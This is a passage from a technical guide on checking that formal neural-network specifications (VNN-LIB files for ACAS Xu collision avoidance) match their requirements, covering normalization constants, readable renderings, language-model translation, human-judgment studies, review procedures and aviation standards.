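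Some general-purpose programming languages, such as F#, can track units, and the same idea would catch several of the mistakes described here. Suppose distances and their normalization constants had the type "feet", and the network accepted only numbers without a unit. Normalization divides feet by feet, which gives such a number. The type checker would then treat the mistakes as follows:

| Mistake | Result with unit checking |
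|---|---|
| Missing normalization | Rejected, because the network would receive feet |
| Double normalization | Rejected, because the formula would subtract feet from a plain number |
| A limit in metres compared with a distance in feet | Rejected or converted |
| 1,200 instead of 1,100 as the divisor for ownship speed | Accepted, because both are in feet per second |
| The two speeds or the two angles swapped | Accepted, because each pair has the same unit |
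| The wrong unit in every declaration, as in the tutorial's comments | Accepted, because the declarations agree |

Until a language supports this, a writer can put the unit in the name, as in `distance_ft`. The software won't check the name, but a reviewer can see the unit wherever the value appears.

### Trusting the compiler

With a high-level language, the assessor has to trust the compiler as well as the verifier. A bug in the compiler could affect every specification that uses it. But many people can test the same compiler, whereas a hand-written conversion may have only one reader. In his June 2026 talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) reported that Vehicle had 22 contributors from seven universities, and that its uses included a drone controller and a drug-delivery system. He also said that it now produces VNN-LIB 2.0 queries.

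It is less clear how much of the compiler has been formally proved correct. In the overview of Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues say that they proved in Agda that compilation to verifier queries is sound. The paper on the compilation algorithm gives only an informal argument. Most steps change one small part of the property, so each can be checked separately. The exception moves the normalization equations to another part of the formula, which is safe because each equation restricts only a newly created variable. The paper leaves a fully formal proof, based on the semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0, for future work.

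Both accounts can be true if the Agda proof covers an earlier or simpler version of the compilation, but an assessor shouldn't assume that it covers the current one. The compiler is written in Haskell, so a proof about the algorithm wouldn't rule out programming errors in it.

The paper also says that the algorithm is sound for any kind of number, provided that the equation solver is. This condition is hard to meet with rounded arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable distances near 1,650 feet are about 0.0001 feet apart, but subtracting the mean gives a number near −18,141, where neighbouring values are about 0.002 feet apart. About 16 different distances therefore have the same normalized value, and no solver can recover the original. The difference is less than a millimetre, too small to matter for collision avoidance, but because of this rounding the equations have exact solutions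 only for real numbers.

An assessor can check the compiler's output for a few important properties without reading the compiler's code. For property 1, the compiled query should contain 0.6, 0.45, −0.45 and about 3.991. The substitute networks from the previous section also work here, since they test every step from the property to the verdict. If someone has already written a VNN-LIB file by hand, the assessor can use a logic solver to compare it with the compiled query.

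### Normalization constants in a separate file

Normalization constants are the main part of the conversion that people still enter by hand. The DNNV example contains ten of them. Alberti and colleagues give the mean score in CAISAR to 50 decimal places, which avoids rounding but is nearly impossible to proofread. The Vehicle compiler does not catch the error in the Vehicle tutorial, which divides ownship speed by 1,200 instead of 1,100. The error also affects the counterexamples, because Vehicle uses the same constants to convert them back to real-world values.

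Vehicle can already avoid this copying. A specification can declare a `@parameter` or `@dataset` without a value, which the user then supplies when compiling. Vehicle could read the means and ranges from a file written by the training code. The ACAS Xu tutorial doesn't do this, but an assessor could reasonably ask for it in a safety-critical project.

Vehicle also stores a hash of each network and dataset file with the verification result. If somebody retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and Vehicle stops treating the old proof as valid. Someone could still verify the new network with the old constants, unless the constants come from the same training run as the network.

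### Training and verifying with the same specification

Vehicle can also turn a property into a loss function, which developers use during training to push the network towards satisfying it. A single specification then serves for both training and verification, so the property used in training can't differ from the one verified. But this makes an error in the property more dangerous. If the writer omits `not` from property 3, a network trained without the property will almost certainly fail verification, and someone will find the error by examining the counterexample. A network trained on the faulty property learns to advise COC in head-on encounters, so the verifier is more likely to prove that the property holds. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developers trained the network on the specification and, if so, have a domain expert label examples that weren't used in training.

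## Presenting a property so that a person can judge it

An aviation expert can recognise a dangerous encounter but usually can't read VNN-LIB, and even a specification in Vehicle or CAISAR looks like code. Labelled examples and replayed counterexamples let the expert judge individual cases, but the expert needs a readable version of the property to judge it as a whole.

### Starting from the verified file

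A review package often includes the requirement in words, the author's notes, and comments in the file. These describe what the author meant to write, so a summary based on them will agree with the requirement even when the file doesn't. A program should therefore produce the readable version from the exact file that the verifier loaded, and ignore the comments. If the author used a higher-level language, the program should start from the compiled query.

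Here is a VNN-LIB file for ACAS Xu property 3, with the limits rounded outwards:

```
; Intruder directly ahead and moving towards the ownship
(assert (and (>= X0 -0.303532) (<= X0 -0.298552)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -0.00955)  (<= X1  0.00955)))
(assert (and (>= X2  0.49338)  (<= X2  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X3  0.3)      (<= X3  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X4  0.3)      (<= X4  0.5)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
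(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

Suppose a faulty version swaps X1 and X2 and has `>=` instead of `<=` in the last four lines. It contains the same numbers and the same comment. Converting both files back to real-world values gives this table:

| | Correct file | Faulty file |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Intruder's position | Within 3.4° of straight ahead | 177.6° to 180° to the left, so almost directly behind |
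| Intruder's heading | 177.6° to 180° to the left of the ownship's, so nearly opposite | Within 3.4° of the ownship's |
| Ownship speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second (581 to 711 knots) | The same |
| Intruder speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second (569 to 711 knots) | The same |
| Violation | Clear of conflict (COC) has the lowest score, or ties for it | COC has the highest score, or ties for it |

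The program can also write out what "unsat" would prove. For the correct file:

> Whenever the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4° of straight ahead, and on a heading 177.6° to 180° to the left of the ownship's, while the ownship flies at 980 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 960 to 1,200, at least one turn scores lower than COC.

For the faulty file:

> At least one turn scores higher than COC whenever the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly behind the ownship and flying within 3.4° of its heading, with the ownship flying at 980 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 960 to 1,200.

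A pilot who has never seen a VNN-LIB file can tell that the second sentence isn't about a head-on encounter.

The program needs the input names and the normalization constants, which the file doesn't contain. As in the earlier checks by hand, these should come from the training code, not from the author's conversion script.

The program also has to describe the file as written, without filling in missing comparisons. It should write "COC has the lowest score" only if it finds all four comparisons. If `(<= Y0 Y2)` is missing, it should report that COC scores no higher than weak left, strong left and strong right, and that no line compares COC with weak right. It also has to round finely enough to keep different bounds distinct. Property 6 covers a range of headings only 0.29° wide, so a table in whole degrees would give both ends as −180°.

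### Tables, plots and scenes

Different forms make different mistakes visible:

| Form | Mistakes it makes easy to see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Table of real-world bounds | Wrong units, missing normalization, reversed limits | Conditions that link two inputs |
| Sentence in controlled English | Inverted output constraints, "and" written for "or" | The size of the region |
| Plot of the input region | Gaps and very thin regions | The output constraint |
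| Typical and extreme inputs | Limits that are too narrow or too wide | Everything between the chosen inputs |
| Counterexample drawn as a scene | Swapped inputs, a forbidden output that is in fact acceptable | The rest of the region |

A compass dial makes a gap in property 3 obvious. The property limits the intruder's heading to between 3.10 and 3.14159 radians, which appears on the dial as a thin wedge on one side of the head-on direction, π, with nothing on the other side. In a table, the same interval looks complete. The intruder's possible positions need a separate plot because they form a patch 300 feet deep and about 200 feet wide, which would be almost invisible on a map of the full 60,760 feet.

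Extreme inputs can raise questions that the bounds alone don't. In property 3, two aircraft flying straight at each other have the most time before they meet when they start 1,800 feet apart at speeds of 980 and 960 feet per second. Even then, they meet in 0.93 seconds, too soon for even a strong turn to change the ownship's course by 3 degrees. This again raises the question of why the property stops at 1,800 feet.

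A scene for a counterexample should show both aircraft, arrows for their headings, the advisory and all five scores. For image networks, the program can draw the lower limits as one picture and the upper limits as another, because a table with hundreds of rows of pixels is too hard to read. Reversed color channels would then show up as wrong colors.

Pictures need testing as well. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found that people with no training in logic could write formal queries about a driving agent and understand the results. But some confused "behind" with "in front of" because they lost track of which car the phrase described. An ACAS Xu scene should therefore label the ownship and always draw it pointing the same way. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) ran three user studies of diagrams for formal specifications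 and quotes a complaint that the standard tool's layout was too complex to show the connections. Diagrams designed for the subject are more likely to help than automatically generated ones.

### Controlled English and FRET

Controlled English is ordinary English restricted to a fixed grammar, so that each sentence has one defined meaning. The best-known tool for writing requirements this way is FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which NASA develops. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which covers a robot that helps people dress, gives the fields of a sentence in FRET's language, FRETISH:

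scope, condition, **component**, **shall**, probability, timing, **response**.

Only the three in bold are compulsory. Property 3 could look like this, with the condition on the encounter shortened to one name:

```
acas_network shall always satisfy
  (head_on_encounter =>
    (coc > weak_left | coc > weak_right |
     coc > strong_left | coc > strong_right))
```

FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another in time. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), the editor keeps the original requirement in a comments field and explains the formal meaning with text, diagrams and a simulator. The requirement's author can use these to check whether the formula matches what they intended.

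People who use FRET tend to like it. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, an industrial partner called the FRETISH versions of the requirements "much more clear" than the originals and said the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning". *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a review of several case studies, also recommends the tool for understanding requirements. These are opinions from people who took part in the projects and don't measure how often a reader of FRETISH notices a wrong requirement.

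NASA researchers have also used FRET to write requirements for TaxiNet, a system that uses a neural network to help steer an aircraft on the ground. One requirement must hold 95 percent of the time, and another is that the aircraft must never leave the runway. These requirements describe the behaviour of the whole aircraft, whereas a VNN-LIB property limits the inputs and outputs of one network.

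A FRETISH sentence also can't show an assessor whether the VNN-LIB file is correct, because the sentence is written before the file. NASA lists runtime monitors and several kinds of code and model checkers among the tools that FRET connects to, but no neural network verifier, so someone would still have to write the VNN-LIB file and could make any of the usual mistakes. The FRETISH grammar is more useful as a template for sentences that a program generates from the file.

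*Plenty to FRET About* explains that FRET's hierarchy of parent and child requirements only organises them and has no logical meaning, so assessors shouldn't treat proof of every child requirement as proof of the parent.

### Language models that write specifications

Large language models can turn requirements into formal specifications, but a specification in the right format often has the wrong meaning. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate requirements for neural networks. A user might write that an image classifier should still recognise a bird if something covers its beak. A language model extracts the object ("beak") and the action ("cover"), a second model finds the beak in the picture, and ordinary code writes the query for the verifier.

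The language models identified objects and actions correctly in 85 to 100 percent of cases. Finding the object was harder. The best single configuration located it in 55 percent of bird pictures, and at least one of the four configurations did so in 83 percent, but a user would have to know which one to trust to get that accuracy. For a table of credit applicants, where each named feature has a fixed position, location accuracy was 100 percent. ACAS Xu is more like the credit table, since "distance" always means X0. The researchers checked the results themselves and did not run a user study.

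In their method, the user must approve the region before the verifier runs. This is a sensible safeguard, but the code generates the query only after that approval, so the user never sees the final specification. The paper's opening example also contains a small discrepancy. The requirement covers applicants "younger than 50", while the suggested constraint is an age of at most 50, which also includes applicants who are exactly 50.

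Most of the other measurements are for linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models write grammatically valid LTL more than 90 percent of the time. For open-ended tasks, it found no study in which fewer than 10 percent of the formulas had the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) used more than 200,000 requirements. Its formulas matched the meaning of the reference formula in only 28 percent of cases, although 86 percent were satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if it doesn't contradict itself, so passing this check is weak evidence that it matches the requirement.

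*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one example, GPT-4o left out an "if … then" and built the rest of the formula on that mistake. If a model turned property 3 from "if the encounter is head-on, the network doesn't advise COC" into "the encounter is head-on and the network doesn't advise COC", any input outside the region would count as a violation, so the verifier would return "sat" for every network. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends that a person check complex requirements that contain an implication.

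Several methods reduce these errors. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports better results from translating into FRETISH first, and cites other work in which a similar intermediate step made translations 18 to 43 percent more accurate. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, use short sequences of events on which candidate formulas disagree, so a person can judge an example instead of a formula.

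Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer is less reliable. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that repeated translations can share an error, which a majority vote then preserves. It instead has the model write the requirement in two languages so different that the model can't reuse the structure of one version in the other.

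### Language models that explain specifications

A language model can also translate a specification back into English, but it may correct the mistake that the translation should expose. For example, a model that reads the comment "directly ahead and moving towards the ownership" might describe the faulty version of property 3 as a head-on encounter, because that makes sense in collision avoidance.

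Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *claimcheck*. Their tool uses two language models. One describes the formal specification in English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the specification removes the last element. The first model describes this accurately, even though the specification names the program `remove_front`.

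Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of wrong specifications that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. An assessor who uses a language model for this job should therefore withhold the requirement, the comments, the author's notes and descriptive file names.

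The two-step tool scored between 87.9 and 93.1 percent, where the score is the average of the share of correct specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected. A single model given both texts and the same background instructions scored 83.0 to 88.9 percent. The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. For specifications in the Lean language, the two-step tool caught 88.4 percent of the wrong ones, while the single model caught 95.9 percent. The two-step method therefore isn't always better for an assessor, who mainly wants to catch wrong specifications. Its advantage also shrank with stronger models. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which translating back into English did worse than asking directly.

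The specifications in the benchmark were short program contracts and mathematical statements, and none concerned neural networks. The researchers made most of the wrong ones by deliberately changing correct ones. The first model also had instructions to ignore parts that carry no meaning, such as a condition that is always true. In a VNN-LIB file, such a condition may be the result of a mistyped limit, so an assessor should see it.

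For simple files like those for ACAS Xu, a fixed template is better than a language model. The files contain only bounds and comparisons, which a template can put into words without relying on expectations about what a collision-avoidance property should require. A language model can then compare the template's sentence with the requirement as an extra check.

### How well people judge formal specifications

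Explanations seem to help people notice problems. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) showed 25 practitioners requirements derived from regulations, first without explanations and then with plain-language ones. The rate at which they identified concerns rose from 40.0 to 59.2 percent, and their confidence rose from 2.44 to 3.42. Part of the improvement may come from reading the same requirement twice. The requirements were also already in English rather than formal notation.

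The results for formal specifications are less encouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits and time windows to temporal logic. For each of 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

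The participants saw the specifications in three formats: a formula, indented English text and a decision tree. On average, they answered 45 percent of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent. They preferred the English text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. This shows that people's preference for a format is poor evidence that they judge more accurately with it, although a study of 62 people could miss a small effect of format on accuracy.

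Participants also tended to approve specifications. Most of their judgments were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An assessor can make the same mistake by approving a property after thinking of one sensible encounter that fits the file.

People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better. But they were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. An expert's confidence in a specification is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

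Siu and colleagues also searched for papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret. Of the 25 relevant papers they found, none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, compared reading and writing LTL. They began the project after a speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk and nobody in the audience corrected it. After a first survey to find common errors, they tested three groups:

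| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Many errors concerned time. People left out "always", or thought "x until y" could hold even if y never happened. Some errors were ordinary logical mistakes, such as writing "x and y" instead of "if x then y", the same error GPT-4o made.

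Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found signs of the same bias towards approval. People were generally better at recognising when a sequence of events satisfied a formula than when it violated one.

### Applying the results to neural network properties

None of these experiments used neural network properties, so we can't infer from their error rates how often an assessor will misjudge one. A property of a single input and output has no "until" or "eventually", so the mistakes about time don't apply. The assessor's task is also simpler than the one in the capture-the-flag experiment, where participants had to imagine every possible plan. The assessor only has to compare the file with the requirement and can leave the search to the verifier.

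People also make ordinary logical mistakes when they read specifications. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study of students learning Z, a specification language based on set theory and logic. The students interpreted 89 percent of symbols correctly but only 79 percent of implications. In another study of Z, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real-world things. Readable versions can cause the same problem, because a phrase such as "approaching aircraft" can lead readers to rely on what they know about aircraft instead of on the stated limits. The sentence should therefore include the numerical limits.

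The tendency to approve probably applies as well, since it appeared with two kinds of temporal logic and with Z. To counter it, Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. For property 3, the assessor could show an expert three versions, without revealing which one the verifier checked:

- the verified file, with headings from 177.6° to 180° to the left;
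- a version that covers headings within 2.4° of head-on, on both sides;
- a version that also removes the minimum speeds.

If the expert chooses either of the other two, the assessor has found a difference between the requirement and the file, and the expert didn't have to spot it in a text that looks finished.

The assessor can also test the reviewers by including the faulty version of property 3, with the intruder behind the ownship, among the properties for review. If the reviewers approve it, their approval of the other properties is weak evidence that those are correct. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned readability experiment with a similar check, in which one specification contains a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory.

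## The order of a review and the records it needs

Few reviewers have time to run every check on every property. VNN-COMP's ACAS Xu benchmark produces 186 verdicts, because it covers four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. A reviewer should start with quick checks for errors that could undermine many of these verdicts at once, and leave slow checks of a single property until last.

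### What to request first

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The approved wording, its version, and the networks it applies to |
| Network and specification | Every ONNX and VNN-LIB file, with its hash |
| Format versions | The VNN-LIB version and the version of the ONNX operator set |
| Preprocessing | The deployed code and settings that prepare the inputs, and the rule that turns scores into an advisory |
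| Constants | The real-world value, unit and source of every number in the specification |
| Verifier logs | The tool's version, all its options, the time limit, and the full output for every query, including timeouts |
| Test results | Witnesses, labelled examples, substitute networks and mutations, including any tests that failed |
| Earlier versions | Every specification file that someone changed after a "sat" result, with the reason |

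A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. If anyone edits the file, the hash changes. The script that starts the verifier should record the hashes when it runs, because hashes recorded later show only which files are in the review package.

If the hashes are missing, the simplest remedy is to run the verifier again on the delivered files. At the competition's limit of 116 seconds per query, rerunning all 186 ACAS Xu queries takes at most six hours.

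Roy and colleagues argue for recording both the VNN-LIB version and the ONNX version. A VNN-LIB file omits the ONNX version by design, so the reviewer has to read it from the network file.

Earlier versions matter because a writer who gets an unexpected "sat" can either correct a real mistake in the file or narrow the property until it passes.

Developers may not keep all of these records under version control. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists datasets and the tools that transform them as items to manage this way, but not formal specifications. The assessor may have to ask developers to add the VNN-LIB files and conversion scripts.

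### The order of the checks

| Step | Check | Cost | What a failure undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match the hashes and versions to the logs | One short script | Every verdict from a mismatched file |
| 2 | Recompute the constants and run a logged input | About ten calculations per property | Every property that uses the constants, possibly all 186 verdicts |
| 3 | Put a network that must fail through the same script | One short verifier run | Every verdict that the script reported |
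| 4 | Ask for a witness | One verifier run per property | One property, on all its networks |
| 5 | Evaluate the output constraint on a good and a bad output | A few minutes per property | One property, on all its networks |
| 6 | Have an expert read the property in plain words and label examples | About 20 examples per property | One property, or some of the cases it should cover |
| 7 | Use threshold networks and mutation | Many verifier runs, and time to interpret them | Usually part of one property |
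| 8 | Compare with a second specification | Writing the property again | Usually part of one property |

Steps 1 to 3 apply to the whole package, and steps 4 and 5 apply to each property file. ACAS Xu has only ten property files, so an assessor with one day can probably finish the first five steps. The last three steps are for properties that passed and that the safety argument depends on.

Reviewers check the constants before they consult the expert, because a wrong constant would waste the expert's time. If the program that puts the property into words uses the wrong divisor for ownship speed, the expert will approve a range of speeds that the verifier never checked. The expert labels examples without seeing the file, so the labelling can happen earlier if that is the only time the expert is available.

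When a check fails, the assessor should stop work on the affected verdicts and send the file back. The corrected file has a new hash and needs a new verdict, so its review starts again at step 1.

### Which check finds which mistake

In this table, "maybe" means the result depends on the example, the change or the second writer. A dash means the check normally won't find the mistake.

| Mistake | Hashes | Constants and logged input | Failing network | Witness | Good and bad outputs | Expert | Threshold networks and mutation | Second specification | Second verifier |
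|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong network or property file | Yes | Maybe | – | – | – | Maybe | – | Maybe | – |
| Missing or double normalization | – | Yes | – | Maybe | – | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | – |
| Constants from another training run | – | Yes | – | – | – | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | – |
| Output limit on the wrong scale | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes | – |
| Inverted output constraint, or "and" confused with "or" | – | – | Maybe | – | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes | – |
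| Empty precondition | – | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Precondition omits cases in the requirement | – | – | – | – | – | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | – |
| Script misreads the verdict | – | – | Yes | Maybe | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Bug in the verifier | – | – | Maybe | – | – | – | Maybe | – | Maybe |

As explained earlier, a second verifier can expose only bugs in verifiers, so its column has a single entry.

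An expert reviewer or a second specification might not catch double normalization, because a verifier option can cause it. In that case the specification file is correct, and reading it alone won't reveal the problem. Running a logged input will, if the assessor uses the same verifier options that were used for the proof.

The row for omitted cases has no "yes". An expert discovers the gap at π in property 3 only if one of the examples has a heading just past π, which is a good reason to choose examples on both sides of every limit.

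### A planted mistake in property 5

Property 5 requires the network to advise strong right when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Strong right is output Y4, so a violation is any other score that is at most Y4. Suppose the writer started from the file for property 3 and kept its four separate lines:

```
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
(assert (<= Y1 Y4))
(assert (<= Y2 Y4))
(assert (<= Y3 Y4))
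```

The verifier joins these lines with "and", but the property needs "or". Everything else in the file is correct, and the verifier returns "unsat". The review then goes as follows:

1. The hashes in the log match the delivered files.
2. The independently recomputed bounds match the file, and a logged input gives the same scores as the deployed system.
3. The assessor takes the substitute network that always advises clear of conflict (COC) and runs it on property 3. The script correctly reports a failure.
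4. With the output constraint deleted, the verifier finds a witness, and an engineer recognises it as an intruder on the left.
5. The assessor writes down a good output, (3, 5, 2, 4, 1), for which strong right just wins, and a bad output, (3, 5, 1, 4, 2), for which weak right just beats it.

The fifth step exposes the mistake:

| Comparison | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Y0 ≤ Y4 | 3 ≤ 1, false | 3 ≤ 2, false |
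| Y1 ≤ Y4 | 5 ≤ 1, false | 5 ≤ 2, false |
| Y2 ≤ Y4 | 2 ≤ 1, false | 1 ≤ 2, true |
| Y3 ≤ Y4 | 4 ≤ 1, false | 4 ≤ 2, false |
| Joined by "and", as in the file | false | false |
| Joined by "or", as required | false | true |

According to the file, the bad output is acceptable. The original "unsat" therefore proves only that strong right never has the highest score, and a network that always advised weak right with these scores would pass. The correction is a single line:

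```
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y4) (<= Y1 Y4) (<= Y2 Y4) (<= Y3 Y4)))
```

Correcting the mistake probably won't change the verdict. In the tests by Alberti and colleagues, the verifier nnenum proved the correct version of property 5 on its published network, so the verdict was "unsat" both before and after the correction. The first "unsat" was still no evidence that the network met the requirement, and a worse network would have received it too. Someone who compared only the verdicts might miss this and conclude that the mistake had been harmless.

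### Who should do what

The domain expert judges the specification's meaning and doesn't need to read VNN-LIB. For ACAS Xu, this is someone who knows how aircraft encounters develop and can decide whether a property may stop at 1,800 feet. People tend to approve specifications that look finished, so the assessor should ask the expert to label examples or choose between versions.

The verification engineer judges the translation, including the output constraint, the witness query, the substitute networks and the mutations. They can report that the file excludes distances above 1,800 feet but shouldn't decide whether that is acceptable.

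Someone who didn't write the specification recomputes the constants from the requirement and the training code, without seeing the author's conversion script. This takes little specialist knowledge, so a small team can give the job to almost any other engineer.

The assessor collects the results and decides who must answer each open question. Every approval should include the approver's name, the date and the file's hash. If the hash changes, the approval no longer applies. Without this rule, an expert's approval of one version can easily be mistaken for approval of the next.

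EASA proposes a similar division for reviewing the conditions in which a machine-learning component will operate, between experts in the surrounding system and experts in developing the component. It also calls for independent quality assurance but lets each project decide how independent it must be.

### When a mistake turns up after acceptance

The assessor should mark the requirement as unproved and tell everyone who relies on the proof, including whoever decides whether the system may keep operating. The network may still meet the requirement, but nobody has shown that it does.

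Next, the assessor needs to know how far the mistake extends, which depends on its cause. A wrong normalization constant affects every property that uses it, and a script that misreads verdicts affects every result it has reported. The planted mistake came from copying a file. The assessor therefore needs to check the same writer's versions of properties 6, 9 and 10, because each of them also requires a particular advisory.

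An old proof can still hold in full or in part. If the faulty file describes every violation of the correct property and some extra cases, its "unsat" result still supports the requirement. This would be true if the file for property 3 used a minimum distance of 1,400 feet instead of 1,500. In the earlier example of a wrong divisor for ownship speed, the old proof of property 1 still covers about a sixth of the intended speeds.

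The verifier then has to check the corrected file on every network the property applies to:

- If the result is "unsat", the requirement counts as proved again, under the new file's hash. The other tests need repeating as well.
- If the result is "sat", the team replays the counterexample through the deployed system. If the system gives the forbidden advice, there is a fault in a system that people may already be using, and its operator has to decide whether to restrict or withdraw it.
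- If the verifier runs out of time, the requirement stays unproved. The old proof can't fill the gap.

Developers who trained the network on the faulty property should also consider retraining it. The team should keep the old file and its log because other decisions may have depended on them. It should add the case that exposed the mistake to the permanent tests.

### What standards and guidance ask for

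In aviation, validation means checking that a requirement is right, and verification means checking that the product meets it. A VNN-LIB file belongs to both activities because it restates a requirement and is an input to a verification tool. The main standards and guidance cover both activities but don't explain how to check such a file.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* on formal methods, describes the classical approach in three steps: modelling the system, defining the requirement mathematically, and applying a formal method. None of these steps compares the mathematical definition with the requirement in words, and no clause heading in the standard mentions such a comparison.

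The standard does specify what some definitions must contain. Developers must describe the input domain with clearly defined attributes. A stability criterion, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes, must define the input space, the output space and the expected property. A specification can meet these requirements and still give distances in metres for a network whose inputs are in feet.

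EASA goes further in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, asking applicants to validate every requirement, including those on preprocessing, and to have experts review the "ranges and interdependencies" of the operating conditions. This expert review is close to reviewing a precondition. But EASA leaves requirements validation to existing system development methods, which predate VNN-LIB, so the experts may never see the file that the verifier loads.

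The paper also calls for documentation of preprocessing, such as harmonising units, and lists three normalization formulas. One subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, and another subtracts the mean and divides by the range. For an ownship speed of 1,145 feet per second, the first gives 0.95 and the second 0.45. The records should therefore state the formula as well as the constants.

EASA calls formal methods "promising" for showing robustness but considers them limited to local evaluations for now. After verification, it expects applicants to confirm the "correctness of requirements-based verification procedures". An assessor can reasonably cite this expectation when asking for specification tests, since the VNN-LIB file is part of the procedure. EASA's paper doesn't describe how to confirm that the procedures are correct.

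When an applicant moves an approved function to a new setting, such as another airport, EASA expects revised limits on the operating conditions but "no requirement validation". This part of the paper could lead a team to skip a needed check, because new limits can leave an old precondition empty, as the 600-knot limit does for property 1. The assessor should repeat the witness queries after any such move.

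EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a 2023 report with Collins Aerospace on formal methods for machine learning. The partners tested these methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, and concluded that the methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The summary identifies scalability as the main difficulty and doesn't discuss how to validate the properties. MLEAP, a research project that EASA launched in May 2022, draws on these results. EASA lists drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of MLEAP's three use cases.

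The standard most likely to change practice is still unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee writing the standard, describes its seventh draft. The draft covers networks that learn from labelled data and don't change in use, up to level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. Its basic unit is the model together with the data processing needed to run it, so the draft also covers normalization code. It leaves requirements to the system level, and the text of the slides doesn't mention formal properties.

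According to the slides, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network whose accepted proof turns out to be about the wrong statement does not clearly fit either category.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Nearest it comes to validating a formal property |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in August 2023 and still current | Lists what a stability criterion must define |
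| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Preliminary guidance, with rulemaking under way | Expert review of operating ranges, and correct verification procedures |
| EASA–Collins ForMuLA report | Completed in April 2023 and not a standard | Uses formal methods to assess intended behaviour |
| SAE International and EUROCAE ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Sets requirements at the system level |

The committee's slides gave June 2026 as the target for ARP6983 / ED-324, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with the supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027. The use cases may show how the committee expects applicants to handle formal properties.

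EASA's rules are also still in development. EASA set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its proposal NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation. A 2026 EASA discussion paper lists requirements definition, verification, validation and configuration control as evidence for AI assurance, but doesn't mention formal specifications separately.

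Guidance outside the standards bodies has a similar gap. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* describes proofs of "formally-specified properties derived from its requirements", but the mistakes in this field occur when those properties are derived. Work on a formal definition of ONNX is also unfinished. Roy and colleagues report that a working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems had announced no release date.

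Until a standard requires these checks, the best place to require them is the project's own plan. EASA already asks applicants to describe their learning assurance process before they start and to state how they will meet each objective. An assessor who reads that plan early can ask the applicant to add the witness queries, output tests and recomputed constants to it, which is much easier than requesting them after the proofs are finished.
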